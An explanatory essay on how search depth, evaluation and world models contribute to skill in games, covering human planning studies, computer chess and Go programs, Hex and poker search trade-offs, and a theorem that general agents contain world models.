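Nobody has built a model that accurately predicts an individual's chess moves, because chess is too complicated. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a simpler game for which such a model is feasible. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search exhaustively in their head.

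The researchers' model evaluates a position by counting features, such as pieces near the centre and lines of two or three that could still become four, and multiplying each count by a weight. It then searches by repeatedly extending the sequence of moves that currently looks best for both sides, discarding moves that look much worse than the best one. To imitate human mistakes, the model adds random noise to its evaluations and randomly ignores some of the features on the board before each move. The researchers adjusted ten numbers to match the model's choices as closely as possible to a given person's. They used these numbers to calculate how deep the person plans, how often they overlook a feature, and how closely their feature weights track the true value of positions.

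The model predicted about 41% of the moves it hadn't been fitted to. It also predicted, more loosely, how long people would think and which squares they would look at. Observers who watched short stretches of play could tell the model's games from people's only 55% of the time.

Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions. They gained 90 Elo points on average, enough to raise an expected score of 50% to about 63%. The researchers used the model to separate the sources of this gain.

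| What the model estimates | Component it is closest to | Contribution in Elo points (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | Search | +36 (± 11) |
| Features overlooked | Encoding | +46 (± 12) |
| Feature weights | Evaluation | −7 (± 3.5) |

These contributions add up to about 75 points, leaving about 15 unexplained. The errors are too large to conclude that overlooking less mattered more than planning deeper. Labeling the second row "encoding" is also an interpretation. The player leaves a visible line of three out of their description of the position, which looks like an encoding error, but in the model the omission takes effect through the evaluation.

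A second experiment gave 30 people a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Fitted depth rose by roughly half a move between the shortest and longest limits, but the players got no stronger. In the fitted model, people overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues offer this only as a potential explanation, and it isn't obvious why more time would make people less attentive. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that extra depth is valuable whatever the quality of the description it starts from.

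The evaluation result in the table may hold only in the laboratory. The researchers also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Like the laboratory participants, these users planned deeper and overlooked less as they gained experience, but their feature weights also improved. Their weights started out worse than those of the laboratory participants, who may have had little left to learn about evaluation in such a simple game.

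The model fits people best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, counting both players' moves. This is more than participants said they looked ahead, and van Opheusden and colleagues give reasons not to take it literally. Noise builds up along each imagined sequence, so the later moves are only a loose plan. The model also stops searching at random, often well after its choice has settled. When the researchers made it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell, but it was still greater for experienced players than for beginners.

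### Can the model tell depth from knowledge?

If a player has learned that a certain arrangement of pieces leads to a forced win three moves later, they can recognise it and move at once, without searching. A model fitted to the player's choices that has no feature for this arrangement can reproduce the move only by searching, so its estimate of how far the player looked ahead will be too high. Efroni and colleagues showed this equivalence between deeper search and a better value function. If the value function could be anything, we can't tell from any record of choices whether a player searched deeper or had a better value function.

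Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't in principle rule out that players use features that the model leaves out. They checked that their method doesn't confuse depth with the weights of the features it includes, and the link between playing strength and depth appeared in all 22 versions of the model in which they could test it. Eye movements add a little evidence that people look ahead. People looked at squares that the model reached as many as seven moves into its search, though someone who recognised a long winning pattern might look at the same squares.

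Participants played slightly faster in later sessions even as their fitted depth increased. The researchers use this to rule out that people planned deeper simply by taking longer. But the finding fits either interpretation, because people would likely also play faster while seeming to search deeper if practice had led to amortised planning.

A more powerful check is to look for what the model leaves out. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains networks on a very large set of people's games to find out how predictable their moves are. Where a network predicts moves that the planning model misses, the model may lack some mechanism. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, this work has led to additions such as a bias in opening moves and different decision-making near the end of the game. The doubt about depth remains, because a network can reveal a pattern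 without showing whether the player recognised it or calculated it.

*Searching for answers*, a commentary by Gobet and Waters (2023), credits the study with showing that players search deeper as they improve, and describes the game as relatively simple. That simplicity matters when comparing search depth with knowledge, because five kinds of feature are enough to describe much of what people do in four-in-a-row, whereas chess and Go contain many patterns that players learn only from long experience or a teacher. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect that experts in those games also know more features.

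They also repeated the recall experiment, with 19 people who had taken part in the five sessions and 19 who had never played. The experienced players were better at reconstructing the features that matter in the game. In one position, 84% of them rebuilt a line of three, compared with 42% of the newcomers. The researchers suggest that a sharper representation lets experienced players evaluate more positions per second and therefore plan deeper. If so, better encoding accounts for some of the 36 points in the table's first row. An experiment could test this by training people to spot the features without letting them play, and then measuring how deeply they plan.

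### Matching the search to the problem

How far ahead a person plans varies with the problem. Eluchans and colleagues gave people 90 puzzles on a phone that required tracing a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing the same point twice. In the easiest puzzles, players could simply keep going to the nearest gem. In others, this led to a dead end, and players had to plan a route through as many as eight gems at once. The researchers compared each person's path, up to the first time they backtracked, with the paths of eight simple planners that differed only in how many gems ahead they looked. For each depth the puzzles required, the planner with exactly that depth most often matched best.

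This suggests that people plan only as deeply as they need to. The evidence is better for the easy puzzles, where a deeper planner could also have matched people's choices. On a puzzle that needs eight gems of lookahead, anyone who succeeds at the first attempt will resemble the deep planner, because shallow planners fail by definition. People's choices also looked more random on puzzles that required more depth. The analysis covered only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the puzzles, and they may have been unusually keen planners.

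Chess players are similarly flexible in how they use their time. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million games. To estimate how much a player would gain from searching in each position, they compared the chess program Stockfish's choice when searching one move ahead with the best move it found at a depth of about 15, and measured the difference in the probability of winning. Players thought for longer when the difference was larger. In ten-minute games, a rise in this difference from 0 to 0.4 was associated with about 6.7 extra seconds of thought. The relationship was stronger among better players, so part of being good at chess seems to be sensing when a position needs calculation. Players need that sense before they have finished calculating, so it probably comes from recognition.

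People also choose what to include in a problem before they search for a solution. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022) had participants navigate mazes and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that mattered for their route. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the underlying theory, in which a planner with limited capacity values a simplified representation by the quality of the plan it leads to, minus the effort of keeping it in mind.

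Suppose the warehouse robot loses one point for each object it includes in its description and one for each step it travels. Leaving out a pallet that blocks the direct aisle would save one point but lose, say, six to backtracking, so the robot should include the pallet. It should leave out a crate in a far corner, because including it would lose a point and change nothing. A less complete description can therefore be better. But ten objects allow 1,024 possible descriptions, and comparing them all could take more work than planning the route with every object included. The theory specifies which simplification is worth having but doesn't explain how people find it so quickly.

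### Playing a game for the first time

Most of these studies tested people who had at least some practice, but general competence also includes coping with unfamiliar tasks. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. They devised 121 board games in which players place pieces on a grid, with different board sizes and rules. In some games diagonal lines didn't count, in others one player got an extra piece on the first turn, and in some the first player to complete a line lost. More than 1,000 people took part, and almost all the games were new to them.

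In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game and judged how likely it was to end in a draw and, if it didn't, how likely the first player was to win. These two numbers give the game's expected payoff for the first player:

P(no draw) × [P(first player wins, if no draw) − P(first player loses, if no draw)]

If someone thinks that 20% of games will be draws and that the first player will win 75% of the rest, the payoff is 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4.

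The researchers' model of these judgements, the Intuitive Gamer, looks one step ahead. It scores each legal move by adding up the move's progress towards a line, the progress it denies the opponent, and its closeness to the centre. In a game that requires four in a row, making a line of three earns 8 points for progress, while blocking the opponent from making one earns about 5.7. The model then picks a move at random, favouring those with higher scores. To judge a new game, it plays six games against itself and averages the results. The researchers compared it with both cruder models and models that search much more.

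| Model | How it chooses moves | Variance in people's payoff judgements explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | One step ahead, with some randomness | 81% |
| Expert Gamer | About five steps ahead, with a more elaborate evaluation | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 10,000 expansions of the search tree, scored by random playouts | 60% |
| Intuitive Gamer without randomness | One step ahead, always the top-scoring move | 53% |
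| Random Gamer | Any legal move | 47% |

People's judgements were noisy enough that no model could be expected to explain much more than 82%, so the Intuitive Gamer explains nearly as much as any model could. The Expert Gamer differs from it in evaluation as well as depth, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of depth. But Collins and colleagues also tested a version of the Intuitive Gamer that searched deeper, and it fitted people's judgements worse too.

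When 302 people played 40 of these games and tic-tac-toe against each other, the same one-step model best predicted their moves. It accounted for most of the moves in 32 of the 41 games. It did less well on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on some games where completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, models that searched deeper fitted people's moves about as well, perhaps because having fewer legal moves makes it easier to think ahead.

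The percentages in the table measure how closely a model resembles people, so they don't show that one step of lookahead is the best way to play. A model that plays better than people will resemble them less. The Expert Gamer and Monte Carlo tree search both come closer to perfect play than the Intuitive Gamer does, and they score lower here partly because they find strong moves that look odd to a beginner. Also, when deep search shows that a position is lost against perfect play, the Expert Gamer may spread its choices over many moves, while a person keeps trying to win.

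People's judgements could differ from the result of perfect play without being wrong, because the question asked them to assume that both players would "play reasonably". If the first player can always force a win, but only by a sequence that no beginner would find, a payoff of 1 is correct for perfect players but a poor forecast for reasonable ones. In the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variance in people's judgements. The Intuitive Gamer's simulations explained 72% of the variance in how games between novices turned out, about as much as people's own forecasts did. One-step play also requires about 500 times fewer evaluations than the Expert Gamer and almost 10,000 times fewer than Monte Carlo tree search.

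The model looks only one step ahead when it chooses a move, but to judge a game it simulates six games to the end, perhaps dozens of moves away. This isn't a deep search, because the model never compares alternatives beyond the next move, but it does use the dynamics model many times. A version that sometimes stops its simulations early fits about equally well. People who think about a new game in this way rely heavily on prediction and do little search.

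Collins and colleagues' estimate of about one step appears to conflict with the four-in-a-row study, where the fitted depth was already about five in the first session. Practice therefore can't explain the whole gap, and some of it probably comes from the models. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted search and evaluation separately to each person, with a method that tends to overstate depth, while Collins and colleagues compared a few model players with largely fixed settings. The two estimates therefore can't be compared directly. Comparisons within each study are sounder, and it seems safe to say that first-time players search little and that practised players probably search more.

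### Skilled players and first-time players

Kuperwajs and colleagues mention a proposal that might reconcile some of the chess results with the four-in-a-row results. Better search may take a player from novice to expert, and better pattern recognition from expert to grandmaster. That would explain why De Groot, who compared experts with grandmasters, found little difference in search, while van Opheusden and colleagues, who watched beginners improve over a few hours, found deeper planning. If so, we can't tell from either study whether search or pattern recognition matters more for skill in general.

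First-time players lack most of what experts know, but the rules give them an exact dynamics model. They can also work out a crude value function from the goal of the game, in which longer lines are better and the opponent's lines are a threat. This is enough for sensible play with hardly any search. But the games all belonged to one family that most people know from tic-tac-toe, and the researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves, so it is unclear how well this would work in chess or in a task without a board. None of the experiments tested how people learn what their actions lead to, as someone entering an unfamiliar workplace must. The experiments also relied on players being able to see the board and tell the pieces apart, an ability that has been surprisingly hard to give machines (Moravec's paradox).

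The evidence from people therefore mildly supports the weak form of the claim if "world model" includes evaluation, but barely bears on it if the term means only prediction. The evidence also depends on people's limited capacity to search. Gobet argues that people have to search selectively and need their knowledge to choose where. A program that knows little about chess can make up for it by examining vastly more positions than any human could.

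## What happens to game programs when search is cut or evaluation is improved

The trade-off between knowledge and calculation in computer chess is older than the first working chess program. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated how long a machine would take to search to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves by each side, there are roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games. A machine that examined one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate which side has the better position. Shannon's sample formula for this mostly adds up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth 9 points and a pawn 1.

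Shannon contrasted chess with Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles. If you write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column, you can tell who is winning, so a machine can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. He thought that nobody would find such a simple, exact rule for chess.

Claude Shannon described two ways a chess program could search. A type A program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Searching three moves deep for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes per move even at a million positions per second. A type B program examines only the promising lines and follows each one until the position is quiet. Otherwise it might stop just after White has captured a queen and count White as a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture.

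Shannon preferred type B, and noted that a chess master in one of de Groot's experiments had considered only 44 positions. But he didn't want programmers to copy people. Computers were fast and accurate but bad at recognising patterns, so he thought they should rely more on "brutal calculation".

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programmers favoured type B until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A stronger. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, a machine with special chess hardware, tied with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. A single playoff isn't much evidence, though, and a selective program also depends on how well it selects moves, because it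 can't find a move it discarded at the start, however deep it searches.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was close to the extreme of type A. Its designers' slides for the Hot Chips processor conference describe 30 computers with 16 chess chips each, which together examined 200 million positions per second. *Deep Blue (chess computer)* gives its typical search depth as six to eight moves, and twenty or more in some lines. Human players typically look two or three moves ahead, according to Plus' *Kasparov defeated*.

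IBM credited Kasparov with examining about three positions per second. At three minutes per move, he would examine 540 positions to Deep Blue's 36 billion, a ratio of nearly 70 million to one, yet the machine won by only 3.5 points to 2.5. Kasparov's knowledge must have made up for almost all of the difference in search. Both sides knew exactly what each move would do to the board, but Kasparov had a far better sense of which moves to consider and which positions were good. The strict definition of a world model excludes both of these skills.

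Even Deep Blue's designers came to care less about speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. The slides describe chip speed as secondary and state the aim of including every evaluation term found in chess books. Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, IBM both doubled the machine's speed and improved its evaluation, so comparing the matches can't separate the effects of search and knowledge.

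Chess programs later returned to selective search. Coding Horror's *Chess* explains that Deep Fritz searched about as deeply as Deep Blue with much less brute force, because it narrowed its search to the strongest lines. In 2006 it beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on an ordinary PC, examining about eight million positions per second.

### What an extra step of depth is worth

Matches between different programs don't isolate the effect of search, because the programs also differ in other ways. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, one of Belle's builders, avoided this problem by having Belle play copies of itself that searched one ply (one move by one side) deeper.

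*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of this and later experiments. In Thompson's first experiment, with depths of three to eight plies, each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average. In his second, run with Joe Condon at depths of four to nine plies, the average was 217. Other researchers found gains of 195 to 232 points per ply with their own programs. If each extra ply multiplied Belle's work by about 5.5, as was commonly assumed at the time, doubling its speed added 90 to 100 points.

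None of these experiments showed clear diminishing returns, but they had far too few games to rule them out. Thompson's matches lasted 20 games each, and a score of 76% in a match that short is compatible with a true lead of anywhere from about 50 to 500 rating points.

Heinz therefore ran seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each, using the commercial program Fritz 6. Four of them show the pattern:

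| Depths in plies | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

Heinz found with 95% confidence that an extra ply was worth less at depths of 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8. As depth increased, the deeper version won less and drew more, but it didn't lose more often. This is what one would expect if chess is a draw with good play and both versions were getting closer to good play. Heinz reports other experiments that support this reading, in which two programs, Crafty and his own DarkThought, still changed their choice of move in about 15% of positions with each extra ply, at depths of up to 14 and 16 plies respectively. The new moves were presumably better, but they won fewer extra games.

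The error bounds imply that depth is worth less when evaluation is better, and one pair of older results bears on this. The builders of the chess program Hitech also tested Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. An extra ply added 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. The difference between these gains is in the predicted direction, but with 16 games per match it could easily be chance.

The Elo gained per extra ply also varies. Levy and Newborn's estimate, cited in *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, is 50 to 70 points, and a participant in *Computer Chess Strength*, a TalkChess forum discussion, puts it at about 50 for modern programs. These programs search so selectively that an extra ply often takes less than twice as long, but it also adds mistakes about which lines to skip. All self-play results may overstate the value of depth, because two copies of a program make the same misjudgements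 and the deeper one never faces an opponent with knowledge it lacks.

### Better evaluation at fewer positions per second

Backgammon provided the first dramatic evidence for the importance of evaluation. Two dice give 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400 and deep search is infeasible. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had a neural network, TD-Gammon, play against itself to learn to evaluate positions. After each move, training adjusted the evaluation of the previous position towards that of the next one, so the results of games gradually affected the evaluations of earlier positions.

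The first version of Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, trained on 300,000 games and compared only the positions its own legal moves led to. It lost to world-class players by 13 points over 51 games, about a quarter of a point per game. A later version, which trained on 1.5 million games and also considered the opponent's replies, lost by one point over 40 games. Tesauro changed both training and search depth, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects, and 40 games is a small sample for a game with dice. Still, the first version played at close to expert level with a one-step search, and it searched no deeper during training.

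DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used learned evaluation, beat Stockfish 8 in a 1,000-game chess match published in 2018, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, a lead of about 52 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, but each of AlphaZero's evaluations took far more arithmetic and ran on special processors that Stockfish couldn't use. AlphaZero also had a learned policy to direct its search. The match shows that a program can win while examining far fewer positions if it chooses and evaluates them well, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

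In August 2020, Stockfish's developers came much closer to a controlled experiment when they replaced its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network and left the search largely alone. The network was slower, so the program examined perhaps half as many positions per second on typical processors. In 60,000 fast games, with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo points. With eight processor threads and twice the time, it gained 89. Both versions had the same amount of time, so these gains already reflect the lost speed. If halving the speed lowers the rating by about 60 points, the better evaluation alone added about 150.

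This is good evidence that better evaluation can help an already strong search program more than examining more positions. It is weaker evidence that knowledge can replace search, because the network learned from value estimates that an earlier version of Stockfish produced.

### The same network with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program of 2017, had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it used search with five seconds per move. When it played the move that its policy ranked first, without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind should score about one point in 200,000 games. Even the lower rating depended heavily on search, because the network had been trained over 29 million games to reproduce the choices of a search that ran 1,600 simulations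 per move.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The researchers tested each network in three ways.

| Network | Policy alone | Value function, one step ahead | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
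| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Replacing AlphaZero's network with Leela's adds between 388 and 515 points, depending on the column. Going from one step of lookahead to 400 simulations adds 478 points with AlphaZero's network and 440 with Leela's. The better network and the search are worth roughly the same here, and Leela looking one step ahead plays almost as well as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Again, search adds slightly less to the better network, although the difference is close to the margin of error. The networks differ in size, training data and much else, so the table can't show what made Leela's better. A larger search budget would also have increased the gain from search.

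Louay Alsakka's *Efficient Thinking* (2026), a paper posted on TalkChess, varied one thing at a time in a single small system. Alsakka trained a 3.45-million-parameter network on positions that Stockfish had evaluated, then measured its strength against Stockfish at several levels.

| What changed | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| Adding a search of 800 simulations per move | 286 |
| Each further doubling of the search, up to 12,800 simulations | about 55 to 65 |
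| Eight times as much training data | about 90 |
| A network 1.4 to 2 times as large | about 0 |

Eight times as much data is three doublings, so each doubling of the data added about 30 points, roughly half as much as a doubling of the search. But search takes time on every move, while the data is needed only for training. At 12,800 simulations, the system took about 14 seconds per move, compared with two milliseconds for the network alone. The ratings have errors of 76 points or more, and Alsakka doesn't expect the ranking to hold for much larger systems.

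The same paper contains a rare direct test of encoding. Alsakka gave networks the same positions in two formats. One used a single code number for the piece on each square, and the other used a separate yes-or-no entry for each type of piece. With equal data and training, networks given the code numbers chose moves that were on average 1.42 pawns worse than Stockfish's best move, while those given the separate entries chose moves that were 0.85 pawns worse. Both formats contained the same information about the board, so the large improvement came purely from presenting it in a form the network could use more easily.

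Shannon's point about quiet positions also applies here. When Alsakka replaced the policy's choice with an exhaustive one-ply search, the program got slightly worse because it would make a capture without checking for the recapture. Searching six plies added 447 points. A very shallow search can be worse than none if the policy already contains the results of a deeper search.

### Chess without explicit search

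Ruoss and colleagues also asked how well a network can play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion values. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict these values. To play, the network estimates the value of every legal move and the program picks the highest, without considering the opponent's possible replies.

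The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. But against other programs there, its rating was only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for Stockfish with the 50-millisecond limit, the source of the training values.

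Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. People resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably than people do. The chess masters who reviewed the games favoured the third reason and found that a single tactical blunder explained most of the losses to programs.

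The network also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all led to a near-certain win, it might start one winning plan, switch to another, and end up with a draw. To prevent this, if all of the network's top five moves had an estimated winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's estimates agreed, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. Some of the wins behind the program's rating were therefore converted with help from an engine that searches. The program's only input is the current board, so it also can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition.

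Unfamiliar positions caused another large drop. Fischer random chess has almost the same rules as normal chess, but the pieces start in a shuffled order. A smaller network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2,054 against programs in normal chess and 1,539 in the shuffled game. A program that relied on search would still have had an exact dynamics model and could have calculated moves in the unfamiliar openings. This 515-point loss seems more important to a claim about general competence than the grandmaster rating.

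Leela's networks play better without search than these transformers do. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows a Leela network finding the only drawing move in a position where the weaker side can build a fortress, a set-up the stronger side can't break through. Search handles fortresses badly because the side with more pieces still has them after ten more moves, so a crude evaluation function gives that side an advantage at every depth. Only better evaluation solves the problem. Another Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level using only its policy, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It also won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100, which is well below grandmaster level.

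These programs are the best-known evidence for the strong claim that a good enough agent can do without search, but they only show that it can do so when choosing a move. Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computation, about 24 years, to produce the values that Ruoss and colleagues used. Leela's policy learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves. Both are amortised planning, and Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than its search-based teacher. TD-Gammon is better evidence for the strong claim because no deep search went into its training, but it succeeded at backgammon, where the dice make deep calculation much less useful.

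A trained network might also do something like search internally as it passes a position from layer to layer. Researchers have to inspect the network to find out, because they can't tell from its playing strength.

### The exchange rate between training and search

If a program can get stronger through either more training or more search, it should be possible to measure how much of one replaces a given amount of the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained many AlphaZero-style agents on boards of up to nine by nine cells, then had them play with different amounts of search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses his data, notes that the search during training always had 64 nodes, so differences along the test-time curve came entirely from search during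 play.

Playing strength rose with the logarithm of training computation. An agent with twice its opponent's training computation won about two thirds of the time, a lead of about 120 Elo points. An agent with ten times as much training as another could match its play with about a fifteenth of the search.

Suppose an agent searches 1,000 nodes per move. With ten times the training, it needs to search only about 65 to play as well, and with a hundred times, about 4. Each tenfold increase in training divides the number of nodes by about 15.8. Since 15.8 to the power of 2.5 is about 1,000, the agent can stop searching altogether after about 316 (10 to the power of 2.5) times as much training. This tradeoff is fairly good for a program that will play millions of games, but terrible for one that will play ten.

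Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. His explanation for why it doesn't is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the agent's moves in every position it might meet. That would explain why search needs little compute for any single decision, but training improves all later decisions at once. The exchange rate also leaves out the search done during training. Every agent trained with a 64-node search, so ten times as much training includes ten times as much of that search.

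Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar logarithmic gains in Connect Four and Pentago, which *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also describes. They calculate that if the same laws hold for chess and Go, AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger. They add that a smaller network evaluates positions faster, which matters when time per move is limited. Stockfish's developers faced the same trade-off and chose a network small enough to leave plenty of time for search.

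### Search in poker

The strongest evidence for search comes from poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands in 2017. Libratus started with a precomputed strategy, then computed a more detailed one for its current situation in the later betting rounds. In a 2024 talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer, though this figure is an extrapolation because nobody trained such a model.

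In 2018, Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos tested a smaller program, Modicum, against Baby Tartanian8, a former champion. Playing only from its precomputed strategy, Modicum lost 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). With search added, it won 6 thousandths, with a margin of error of 5. Modicum's strategy had taken about 700 core-hours to compute (one core-hour is an hour's work by one processor core), while Baby Tartanian8's had taken 2 million. Searching for less than 20 seconds per hand on a four-core computer made up for this nearly 3,000-fold difference.

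Brown's figure of 100,000 may be consistent with the modest exchange rate in Hex. At Jones's rate, 100,000 times as much training replaces about a million times as much search. If looking up a stored move takes 20 microseconds, a 20-second search takes a million times as long. Hex and poker are very different games, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But the arithmetic shows why search can look so powerful. A program with no search uses so little computation per move that multiplying it by a million is practical, whereas multiplying an already large amount of training by 100,000 is not.

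Besides looking further ahead, search let these programs represent the current situation in more detail. To make the advance computation manageable, Libratus sorted about 2.4 billion possible card combinations in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups and treated all the hands in a group alike. When it computed a new strategy during play, it could distinguish between hands that the stored strategy had grouped together. A search can include more detail because it can concentrate on one situation, whereas a stored strategy has to cover them all. Some of the benefit that Brown attributes to planning therefore came from a more precise description of the current situation, or better encoding.

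### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from this history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, using chess as his first example and Go as his second. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that use more computation eventually work better. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' insights turn out to matter so little.

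Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows. His argument is therefore against handwritten knowledge, and it doesn't favour search over a learned value function or a learned world model. Stockfish fits this argument well, since its developers replaced the handwritten evaluation with a learned one and kept the search. Deep Blue fits less well, because its designers put so much knowledge from chess books into the chips. Sutton's essay doesn't settle whether additional computation should go to training or to search, so anyone making that choice has to measure how much search a given amount of training can replace on the task at hand.

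### Game programs in 2025 and 2026

The strongest chess programs still combine search and evaluation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17, which searches with a neural evaluation, the strongest engine. By July 2026 Alsakka was using its successor, Stockfish 18, as the standard for judging other programs' moves. Programs and people now learn from the output of such engines, so it has become hard to find strong chess knowledge that does not come partly from search.

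General language models can play chess without having trained mainly for it, and some of their failures come more from losing track of the board than from failing to look ahead. Planning further ahead doesn't help a model that is wrong about where the pieces are. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, reached a rating of 1,755 against programs on Lichess when it was given the game as a list of moves and continued the text. GPT-4 was more capable in general, but Ruoss and colleagues note that at the time it struggled to finish a game without making illegal moves. In August 2025 the data science platform Kaggle held a knockout tournament for eight general models, most of which wrote out their reasoning before moving. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, guessed that o3 played at about 1,200. Kimi K2, a Chinese model,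 lost all four of its games because it repeatedly failed to produce a legal move.

That tournament is a poor guide to current models, which are much more capable. Google DeepMind had already shown that language models can do far better with suitable training. It trained one on chess and other board games to keep track of the board, propose moves and evaluate positions, then let the model search using its own predictions instead of an external program that applies the rules. The model played chess at grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than a conventional engine, and the search made it considerably stronger.

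## What capable networks contain: a theorem and inspections

A network that plays well without search may have learned a world model, a planner or both. Researchers can investigate this by proving what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, whatever its design, or by examining the internals of trained networks.

### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of long goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and always observes the full state. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a crate, delivering it and returning to the charger, or a choice between several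 such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Goal depth differs from planning depth because one sub-goal can take any number of steps.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but a failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The same δ applies to every goal up to depth n.

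Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. By observing only which actions the agent chooses under different goals, anyone can then calculate an estimate of P that is wrong by at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a P of 0.7, the largest possible error is:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
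| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on deep enough goals must have learned an accurate model. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. For goals of depth 101 and a δ of 0.1, the estimate for an event with a 1% probability can be off by 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

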